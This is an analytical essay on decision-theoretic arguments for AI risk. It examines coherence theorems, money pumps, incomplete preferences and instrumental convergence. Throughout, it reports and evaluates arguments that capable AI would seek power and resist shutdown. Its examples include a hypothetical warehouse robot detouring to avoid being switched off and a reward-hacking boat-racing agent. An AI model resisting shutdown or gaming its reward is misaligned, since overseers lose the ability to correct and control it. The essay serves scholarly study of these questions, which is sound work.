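# How different meanings of "utility", "rationality", "risk aversion", "agent" and "optimizer" have shaped decision-theoretic arguments about AI risk

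## Which argument is at stake, and what do its words mean in each field?

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, between options whose results are uncertain. Economists, statisticians and philosophers built most of it in the twentieth century with human choosers in mind. From about 2008, writers worried about advanced artificial intelligence began to apply it to machines, because it seemed to let them predict the behaviour of systems that nobody had yet built without knowing how those systems would work inside. One family of arguments from that period has lasted. Its proponents conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will act as a maximizer of expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes. They then argue that such a system will gather resources and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, whatever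 its designers built it to do.

The debate over this argument relies on the terms "utility", "rationality", "risk aversion", "agent" and "optimizer". All five had settled uses before anyone applied them to AI risk, but those uses differ between economics, philosophy and machine learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data or from trial and error). A reader may therefore make the mistake of accepting one step of the argument in one sense of a term and drawing the next step in another. Whether anyone has made that mistake is a separate question from whether the argument depends on it, and neither has an obvious answer.

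### The argument in four steps

1. A sufficiently capable AI system avoids self-defeating choices, meaning choices that together leave it worse off by its own preferences.
2. A system that avoids self-defeating choices behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.
3. A system that maximizes expected utility pursues goals.
4. A system that pursues goals will, for almost any goal, seek power and resist shutdown.

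The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives an early, compact version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro argued that an agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility is open to exploitation and can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Business rivals and competing species exploit such weaknesses, but only those they have already found. A machine able to rewrite its own program could look for every weakness in advance, and Omohundro expected it to remove them unless doing so took too many resources.

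The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the first two steps at much greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In its examples of pizza toppings, fruit and hospital budgets, if no consistent set of relative values fits someone's trades, then different trades would have left that person with more of one good and no less of any other. Yudkowsky concludes only that if a machine makes no blunders visible to humans, they *can view* it as having consistent utilities, at least approximately, since perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. This reasoning is now called the coherence argument, and a series of trades that leaves an inconsistent chooser poorer is called a money pump.

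The fourth step is usually attributed to a philosopher, Bostrom (2012), whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* named it instrumental convergence. The idea is that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent with a goal for the future can act to achieve it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival itself. Giving an agent a modest goal would not obviously limit its use of resources. An expected-utility maximizer built to make 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on checking that there really are 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued. Bostrom adds qualifications that summaries tend to omit. A program that can copy itself need not care about any one body, and an agent with powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding.

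Bostrom does not support the first step. In a short passage in the same paper about betting schemes that exploit inconsistent beliefs, he concludes that an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers has little reason to remove every inconsistency.

The third step has the least written in support of it. Omohundro makes it true by definition, since the talk begins by taking an intelligent system to be one "attempting to accomplish some goal". Bostrom also starts with agents that have final goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) summarises the argument without using expected utility: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once someone has turned you off, you should try to stay on. This short form of the argument assumes a goal and doesn't need the first two steps. The long form needs them because it tries to show that capable systems will have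 goals at all.

Another argument also leads to the third step. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present a simpler argument alongside the coherence argument: systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated work, so developers will build them on purpose, or training will produce them without developers intending it. A flaw in the wording of the coherence argument would not affect this second argument, so no finding about words could show by itself that advanced AI is safe.

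### Lotteries, four axioms and a theorem

The second step relies on a result that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving home without an umbrella, for example, might be a lottery with an 80 percent chance of getting wet. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) takes preferring lottery A to lottery B to mean being disposed to choose A when both are available. Four axioms constrain these preferences.

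- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Example: someone torn between careers in law and in music either prefers one of them or would let an extra dollar settle it.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Example: someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over water takes tea over water.
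- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough. Example: someone who prefers ten dollars to five, and five dollars to a broken leg, will accept some minute risk of a broken leg to get ten dollars instead of five.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, then mixing the same chance of C into both leaves the preference as it was. Example: someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

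The theorem, as the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it, is that preferences obeying all four axioms come with a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries *L* and *M*

*L* is at least as good as *M* exactly when Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and *L*(ω) is the probability that *L* gives to ω. The two sums are expected utilities. A proof of this kind, which turns axioms about preference into a function that the agent can be described as maximizing, is a representation theorem.

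We can assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Continuity ensures that such a *p* exists, and independence ensures that the same utility applies when the outcome is part of a larger gamble. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero and unit of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and *au* + *b* represents the same preferences as *u* for any positive *a*. We cannot add up these utilities to learn how well an agent's life went, or compare them with another agent's.

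The axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. In Yudkowsky's version of an example named after the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference implies *u*($1m) > 0.9 *u*($5m). The second implies 0.45 *u*($5m) > 0.5 *u*($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 *u*($5m) > *u*($1m). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because each gamble in the second pair is just a 50 percent chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first pair, and otherwise pays nothing.

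In economics, risk aversion depends on how utility changes with money. A risk-averse person prefers $50 for certain to a coin toss between $100 and nothing, although both average $50. Economists represent this preference with a utility function that flattens as wealth rises. If utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, and the coin toss has an expected utility of 5. This person still maximizes expected utility, because the shape of the utility function already accounts for their risk aversion.

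Bales distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an AI maximizes expected utility. The system might represent probabilities and utilities internally, compute the expected utility of each option and pick the highest. Or it might only act as if it did, in which case the claim doesn't specify how the system works internally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the second reading, because it describes how the system behaves. A utility function in this sense is an as-if utility.

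### States, actions, reward and policy

People who train AI systems use a related set of ideas. In reinforcement learning, a central method for training systems that act, the system learns a task from scored attempts rather than from instructions written by the designer. After each attempt, a small adjustment makes well-scored behaviour more likely, and this cycle often repeats millions of times. At each moment the world is in some *state*. The system observes that state, often only partially, and takes an *action*. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The *policy* is the rule, learned or designed, that maps the system's situation to its action. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the scores.

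An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected total reward, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ], whether or not any training process finds it. This has the same mathematical form as expected utility, with total reward in place of *u*. But a designer writes the reward function before the system has learned anything, while an economist works out the utility function from choices already made. The two can differ greatly. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was trained on the points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of racing.

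Some methods deliberately join the two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers observe a person's behaviour, assume that it roughly maximizes a sum of rewards, and infer a reward function that would explain it. "Reward" here is used to explain observed behaviour, as an economist uses utility, whereas in the boat race it was what the designer gave the system to maximize.

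### One warehouse robot, described three times

Suppose a robot carries parcels from shelves to a packing bench. A worker walks towards it to press its off switch. The robot takes a longer aisle than usual and comes within the worker's reach only after setting the parcel on the bench.

An economist writes down what the robot chose and what it could have chosen instead. Suppose the short aisle gave a 30 percent chance of reaching the bench before the worker reached the switch, and the long aisle gave 95 percent. If a delivered parcel has a utility of 1 and an undelivered one 0, the long aisle has an expected utility of 0.95 and the short aisle 0.30, so the robot's choice of the long aisle fits this utility function. The choice fits equally well with a function that assigns 1 to long drives and ignores parcels, and only more observations could distinguish the two. The economist calls the robot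 rational if its choices as a whole obey the axioms, regardless of how it is wired.

A philosopher wants to know whether the robot took the long aisle *in order to* deliver the parcel. One way to find out is to change the surroundings. Levine gives the case of a thermostat rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. Whenever the room cools, it turns on the air conditioner and cools the room further. Similarly, a robot that kept carrying parcels to the old spot after someone had moved the bench would not be goal-directed, in the sense of aiming at an outcome and adjusting when circumstances change. The philosopher may also doubt that good planning is enough for rationality. On some views, a robot that would run over a worker's foot to save a second is failing to respond to a good reason not to, however consistent its choices.

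A machine-learning researcher would explain the detour by the robot's training in a simulator months earlier. The reward function gave one point for each parcel on the bench and subtracted a hundredth of a point per second. Simulated people wandered about the aisles, and runs in which the robot went round them scored higher, so training strengthened that response. If nobody in the simulator ever pressed an off switch, the policy may respond to the worker as it would to any other obstacle, and the detour has nothing to do with staying on. The researcher calls the robot an agent because it selects actions, and uses "optimizer" for the algorithm that adjusted the policy during training, which need not be running in the warehouse.

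All three people could be right and still disagree about what the robot will do tomorrow if each relied on only one description. "The robot avoids shutdown" fairly summarizes one afternoon's choices, but whether it predicts what happens when the worker carries a remote control depends on facts found only in the second and third descriptions.

| Word | Economics | Philosophy | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
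| Utility | A number that represents a ranking of options | Often happiness or well-being, as in utilitarian ethics | A score to maximize, often the same thing as total reward |
| Rationality | Having preferences that obey the axioms | Responding correctly to reasons | Acting to get the best expected result on a given measure |
| Risk aversion | Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average | In some theories, giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability | Marking down policies whose total reward varies widely or can fall very low |
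| Agent | Whoever makes the choices | A being that acts on beliefs and intentions | The system that selects actions in an environment |
| Optimizer | A chooser who takes the best option available | In writing on AI risk, a process that steers the world towards certain outcomes | The algorithm that adjusts a model during training |

The table simplifies how each field uses these words. Economists also use "agent" for someone who acts on another person's behalf. Many philosophers use "utility" exactly as economists do, and Yudkowsky warns readers that utilitarianism is a separate doctrine. Computer scientists have never settled on one meaning of "rational" either. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds no unified definition. It reports four different standards of rationality from the work of Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook,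 ranging from maximizing expected utility with every action to doing as well as any program could on the same hardware. Writers on AI risk have often called the AI itself an optimization process. For example, the forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* describes an imaginary genie as "a powerful optimization process".

Bostrom, who helped develop the argument, anticipated some of these confusions. He framed his 2012 paper around "intelligence", meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than that. For example, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit considered this man irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that he could be highly intelligent. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most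 people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

### Equivocation, and a test for it

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. The textbook example is "Only man is rational; no woman is a man; so no woman is rational", where "man" first means the human species and then the male sex. A related problem arises when two people use a word differently and argue for years because they think they disagree about the world.

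A well-known test for the second kind of trouble is to distinguish the senses of the disputed words and see whether any disagreement remains. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes up a puzzle from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means getting behind it. Once people distinguish these senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

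Chalmers's method of elimination can test whether a dispute is verbal even when nobody can define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and any terms they agree are synonyms. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that would, if they are reasonable, settle the original dispute once settled. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly substantive. Otherwise, it was very probably verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", a variant gives each side's definition its own numbered term. Two people arguing over freedom can ask whether they disagree about freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants, or freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The result depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. Agreement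 can also be merely verbal. Two researchers who both accept that advanced AI will be rational may have agreed on nothing if by "rational" one means consistent and the other means wise.

The same procedure works on a single argument if we treat its premises as the parties. The second and third steps above both use the phrase "maximizing expected utility". Without that phrase, the second step becomes the claim that if a system avoids self-defeating choices, its choices fit the pattern that von Neumann and Morgenstern described. The third step, in the form that makes it obviously true, becomes the claim that a system that ranks outcomes and works to bring about the high-ranking ones pursues goals. Both claims sound reasonable, but they no longer connect, because the third step requires a fact about what produces the system's choices and the second provides only a fact about the choices themselves.

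This does not yet refute the argument, because a defender can add the missing step and argue for it openly. Omohundro offered a candidate in 2008 when he argued that a system that expects to rewrite itself has reason to make its present goals explicit, so that later versions keep them. This is a claim about the world, and it can still be made under the ban. But it applies to systems that already have goals, so it would explain why a system states its goals explicitly, not why it has them.

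Later sections apply this test to each of the five words. Chalmers allows one exception. Some words are so basic that a speaker who gives them up can no longer state the issue, so a real disagreement looks empty; "good" may be one. In the warehouse example, at least, speakers can do without "goal", though it may seem just as basic because "aim", "purpose" and "trying" have to go with it. Someone can instead move the bench and watch where the parcels go.

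## Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't involve trades, competition or losses. Anyone who argues that a system will maximize expected utility because it avoids self-defeating choices therefore also needs a reason to think that breaking an axiom leads to such choices. Writers on AI risk have usually cited "coherence theorems" as that reason, but the phrase has referred to three different things.

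- *A representation theorem*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is pure mathematics.
- *A money-pump argument* adds assumptions about how an agent trades, what it foresees and what it remembers. It concludes that someone who breaks a given axiom can end up paying for nothing.
- *A prediction about machines* is the claim that developers, training or the machines themselves will remove whatever breaks the axioms.

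A mathematician can check a representation theorem line by line, while a critic can reject a money-pump argument by rejecting one of its assumptions about trading. Even if the theorem and the argument were both beyond doubt, the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility could still be false. The broad use of "coherence theorems" continues in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which applies the term to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two later representation theorems, though it mentions that all three start from axioms about preferences.

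### A money pump with prices

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the most thorough recent defence of the axioms. It opens with a job candidate in 1955 who has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, each time giving up a little money for more prestige, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The candidate starts with A. The dean charges $20 per swap to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

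A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid paying for all three swaps. Suppose the dean will stop at the first refusal. The candidate would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and $60 poorer. Keeping C after paying only $20 is better, so the candidate would refuse the second swap. The candidate therefore accepts the first swap and keeps C, which is worth the $20.

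The dean can still exploit a candidate with this foresight by changing the offers. The dean first offers to go away for $20, leaving the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer to swap A for C. The candidate would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and keeping A for $20, and the candidate pays as long as they prefer A to B by more than $20. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of this kind can extract more than a million dollars if small changes in money don't alter the candidate's preferences.

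In this argument, Gustafsson assumes that the candidate reasons backwards from the last offer and, at each step, considers only the options still available. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in any *possible* situation, so it doesn't matter whether anybody will ever meet this dean. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that it is useful to have preferences without cycles.

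Economists also use "money pump" for something they can measure in shopping records. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines it as the amount a trader could earn by selling a consumer, at each date's prices, what they bought on that date and buying back what they bought on another. For one good and two dates, this amount is (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *p* is the price and *x* the quantity. If a household buys four loaves in May at $3 and two in June at $1, the trader makes (3 − 1) × (4 − 2) = $4. The records contain no money pump exactly when some utility function that adds leftover money to the value of the goods explains all the purchases. So at least one theorem connects exploitation with utility, but it covers purchases at known prices rather than gambles, and therefore can't show that anyone maximizes *expected* utility.

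### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley then examined the results that AI safety writers had cited.

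| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An expected-utility function fits preferences exactly when they obey the four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem | Any link to dominated strategies |
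| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or when it updates them in a non-standard way | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances | Proof that preferences are complete and transitive, which it assumes |

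The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, because it does involve dominated strategies. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, and the argument was supposed to show that capable agents will have such preferences. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Omohundro overlooked completeness and treated the absence of cycles as equivalent to transitivity, though transitivity is a stronger condition.

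Thornley also objected to the conclusions people draw. Philosophers who use money pumps conclude that rationality *requires* an agent to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety writers conclude that sufficiently advanced agents *will* satisfy it. People often break requirements, so the second conclusion needs its own support.

### Two jobs and a pay cut

Most of the dispute has been about completeness. One argument for it is that an agent has to do something. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) held that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions at all. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that economists have often defended completeness in the same way, by pointing out that "people, in the end, make choices".

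An agent that has to choose between two options may choose arbitrarily. Suppose a nurse has offers from a hospital and a research ship, both at $60,000 a year, and prefers neither. To test whether the nurse is exactly indifferent, we can raise the hospital's offer by $1,000. If the nurse was indifferent, they will now prefer the hospital. If they still have no preference between the jobs, even though they prefer more pay for the same job, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

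These preferences seem to expose the nurse to a money pump. The nurse starts with the hospital job at $60,000. A recruiter offers to swap it for the ship, and the nurse, having no preference against the swap, accepts. The recruiter then offers to swap the ship for the hospital job at $59,000. The nurse has no preference against that swap either, and accepts. The nurse now has the original job at $1,000 a year less.

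However, nothing in the nurse's preferences required either swap. Thornley proposed a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The nurse turned down the hospital job at $60,000 when taking the ship job. The hospital job at $59,000 is worse, so the nurse refuses it and stays on the ship. Refusing doesn't go against the nurse's preferences, because the nurse never preferred the lower-paid hospital job to the ship.

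The rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose such an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, which leaves Z. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then Z is worse than Y and Y is worse than X, so by transitivity Z is worse than X too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than X and taken X in the first place.

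The nurse's preferences would be familiar to economists. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who have denied that rationality requires it. Economists can still model preferences without the axiom. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that preferences which meet the remaining axioms correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. On the usual reading, the agent prefers one option to another only if every member of the set ranks it higher. One utility function might give the hospital at $60,000, the hospital at $59,000 and the ship the values 10, 9 and 4, while another gives them 5, 4 and 10. Both rank the better-paid hospital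 job above the worse-paid one, so the nurse prefers it. The first ranks the ship below both hospital jobs and the second ranks it above both, so the nurse has a preference gap between the ship and each hospital job.

Economists have since tried to measure such gaps. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, define what it means for one person's preferences to be more incomplete than another's, and separate incompleteness in beliefs from incompleteness in tastes. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so two options may not be comparable. They show how data on a population's choices, combined with a suitable outside source of variation, can rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. These papers show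 that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still choose in an orderly way that a theorist can describe, though they are not evidence about AI.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump, and what the rule costs

Gustafsson agrees that the recruiter's scheme is poor, since the nurse may stop after the first swap. He therefore builds what he calls a forcing pump, in which rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. In the job example, the nurse again starts with the hospital job at $60,000 and receives up to four offers in a known order. Accepting any offer ends the series.

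1. The hospital at $59,000.
2. The hospital at $58,000.
3. The ship at $60,000.
4. The ship at $59,000.

Suppose that differences of $2,000 never settle the choice between hospital and ship, and that the nurse is cautious, accepting an offer whenever going on might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer, the nurse might take the ship at $59,000 or keep the hospital at $60,000. At the third offer, going on might therefore lead to a lower-paid job on the ship and can't lead to anything the nurse prefers to the ship at $60,000, so the nurse would accept. The second offer is then a choice between the hospital at $58,000 and the ship at $60,000, and the nurse might take either. At the first offer, going on might lead to the hospital at $58,000 and can't lead to anything the nurse prefers to the hospital at $59,000. The cautious nurse therefore accepts a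 $1,000 pay cut at the first offer, although refusing every offer would have kept the hospital job at $60,000.

Thornley's rule stops this pump too. A nurse who follows it won't take the hospital job at $58,000 after refusing it at $59,000, or the ship job at $59,000 after refusing it at $60,000. The nurse can safely go on past the first offer, and ends up in one of the two jobs at full pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, which is to stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow this rule, but he denies that it does. On his view, the ship at $60,000 is already gone by the fourth offer, and refusing the ship at $59,000 because of that lost offer would be worrying about a sunk cost. Since the nurse doesn't prefer the hospital, it isn't irrational to take the ship.

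This is a reasonable claim about what rationality requires, but it gives little support to the prediction about machines. If the nurse may rationally abandon the plan, the nurse may also rationally keep to it, and an engineer can build a system that always does. Gustafsson's principles imply that such a system would be imprudent to go past the first offer, because he holds that the prudence of a choice can't depend on what the agent will do later. That is an odd verdict, since the system never ends up worse off. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will have complete preferences needs to show that it *won't* follow a rule like Thornley's, not just that it need not.

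The disagreement about completeness also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs. His argument against cycles doesn't rely on it, so an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to avoid the candidate's circular preferences. But most of the case for maximizing expected utility doesn't apply to that agent.

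Thornley's rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, so its behaviour depends on its history. A nurse who gave up the hospital at $60,000 for the ship will refuse the hospital at $59,000, while another nurse with the same preferences who started on the ship may accept it. The agent also needs to know which offers are coming. If offers take it by surprise, everything still available may be worse than something it refused. Thornley replies that such losses are due to ignorance rather than incomplete preferences, since surprises also hurt agents with complete preferences.

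A subtler difficulty is that gaps may disappear as the agent makes choices. After taking the ship, the nurse refuses every hospital job below $60,000, just like someone who ranked the ship and the hospital at $60,000 equally. Several people made this point in online discussion of Thornley's argument, and one suggested that an agent which follows the rule for long enough behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and then maximized it. This would be a serious problem for Thornley, because he hopes to use gaps to make AI safer. An AI with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to spend resources on changing when it happens.

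### Do incomplete preferences complete themselves?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes the strongest argument that incomplete preferences are unstable. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued the opposite, that a system could have incomplete preferences without following a dominated strategy. The 2023 paper models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade.

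Two friends, John and David, are sharing a pizza. They will get a few random offers to exchange it for one with a different topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John therefore vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract before the offers begin, under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with some probability. They can choose these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy just as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Each gains a point of utility whenever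 pepperoni replaces mushroom. The contract fills in the committee's missing preferences and leaves it better off by its original ones. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences by committing or modifying itself.

They present this as an intuitive argument, not a general proof, and list several weak points. The argument requires John and David to have similar expectations about future offers. It also assumes that the two ignore the future each time they trade, yet plan for it carefully when they write the contract.

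Petersen (2023) answered with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which generalizes Thornley's rule. At each point, the agent chooses any plan that is acceptable given what is still available and that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this procedure never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover cases with uncertainty and several theories of how agents should plan ahead, although some need extra conditions. Petersen thinks the pizza argument is wrong about how the committee has to choose. In that argument, John and David never move to a topping they can't compare with the one they have, so they miss opportunities. A different policy can avoid this without filling the gaps in their preferences.

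Petersen also argued that options the agent hadn't thought of may close some of its gaps in practice, but never all of them. If no such options turn up, its initial choice among the acceptable plans stays open. The nurse can rank hospital jobs against each other and ship jobs against each other, but the choice between the best hospital job and the best ship job would stay open however many offers came.

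Petersen counts a gap as open if the agent could have chosen either way at the start. Wentworth objected in a comment that what matters for safety is what the agent does afterwards. If an AI picks one of its acceptable plans in the first second and then behaves like a utility maximizer for good, the gap has closed immediately. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. The mule chooses arbitrarily, but once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. That is fine if we only wanted an arbitrary choice, but less reassuring if the mule will now resist anyone who tries to move the hay. Under their stated conditions, Petersen's theorems successfully answer the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. They don't settle whether the resulting behaviour would be safe, or whether ordinary training would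 produce it.

### From "required" to "will"

The prediction about machines needs evidence about how people build AI systems and what happens to those systems. Bales examined this prediction directly in 2023. The case for it is that there is strong pressure to make AI competent, since researchers work to improve the systems, weak ones fail in the market, and AI increasingly helps to develop its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this pressure should also make systems less exploitable.

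Bales accepts that there is pressure toward coherence but doubts that it produces full coherence. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can make a board's preferences cyclic even if each member's are consistent. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because nobody uses a money pump against them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. Bales offers this only as a suggestive comparison, and a board is much less unified than a single trained system.

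More generally, protection from money pumps may not justify the effort of making a system consistent. To pump a real system, someone must know its preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods in question. A swindler who can do all that can usually lie or make threats instead, which works just as well on a victim who satisfies every axiom. The work of making the system consistent could instead go into making it better at, say, finance. Exact expected-utility maximization over a detailed description of the world also takes more computation than any system could carry out. Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent with limited resources may do better by its own standards if it doesn't try to maximize expected utility.

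An AI with circular preferences might not even prefer a successor with consistent ones. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to trade C for A, which its designer considers a change for the worse. So we can't assume that a system able to modify its own preferences, or to choose those of its replacement, will remove every cycle.

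Nobody has a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, the same to avoid a 1 percent chance, the same to avoid a 0.1 percent chance, and so on without end. The benefit keeps shrinking, but the agent always gets something for its penny. An AI that gave infinite weight to some disaster might behave this way without any trader being able to profit reliably from it.

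Bales ends with a weaker prediction, that the pressure towards competence will probably bring AI closer to expected-utility maximization than it would otherwise be, mostly in situations it meets often and especially where someone is likely to exploit it. This is a plausible prediction rather than a theorem, and researchers can check it by testing systems, as some have begun to do with language models.

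### How much of the dispute was about the word "theorem"?

Many of the replies to Thornley were about his claim that there are no coherence theorems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a coherence theorem with a two-line proof. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and from which no round trip extracts money. If this agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then someone would have to pay the agent to go back to 1. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, while an expected-utility maximizer needs transitive ones.

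Another of Gustafsson's examples shows the difference. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. These preferences contain no circle of strict preferences, but no utility function can represent them, because it would have to give all three cups the same number and also give the cup with three lumps a higher number than the cup with one.

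Yudkowsky went further and declared Thornley's thesis refuted. He combined the usual money pump against cyclic preferences with the complete class theorem and an argument about completeness. An agent with no preference between two incomparable goods shouldn't object to swapping them, he argued, so an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction is most profitable. Thornley gave the same answer about cycles and transitivity, and added that an agent following his rule would object to the swap that completes the pump. Another commenter did find a pump for one way of breaking transitivity without a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The agent pays $1 to go from C to B and $1 to go from B to A, then accepts $1 to return to C, and is $1 poorer. Thornley conceded that case but noted that it doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between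 A and C.

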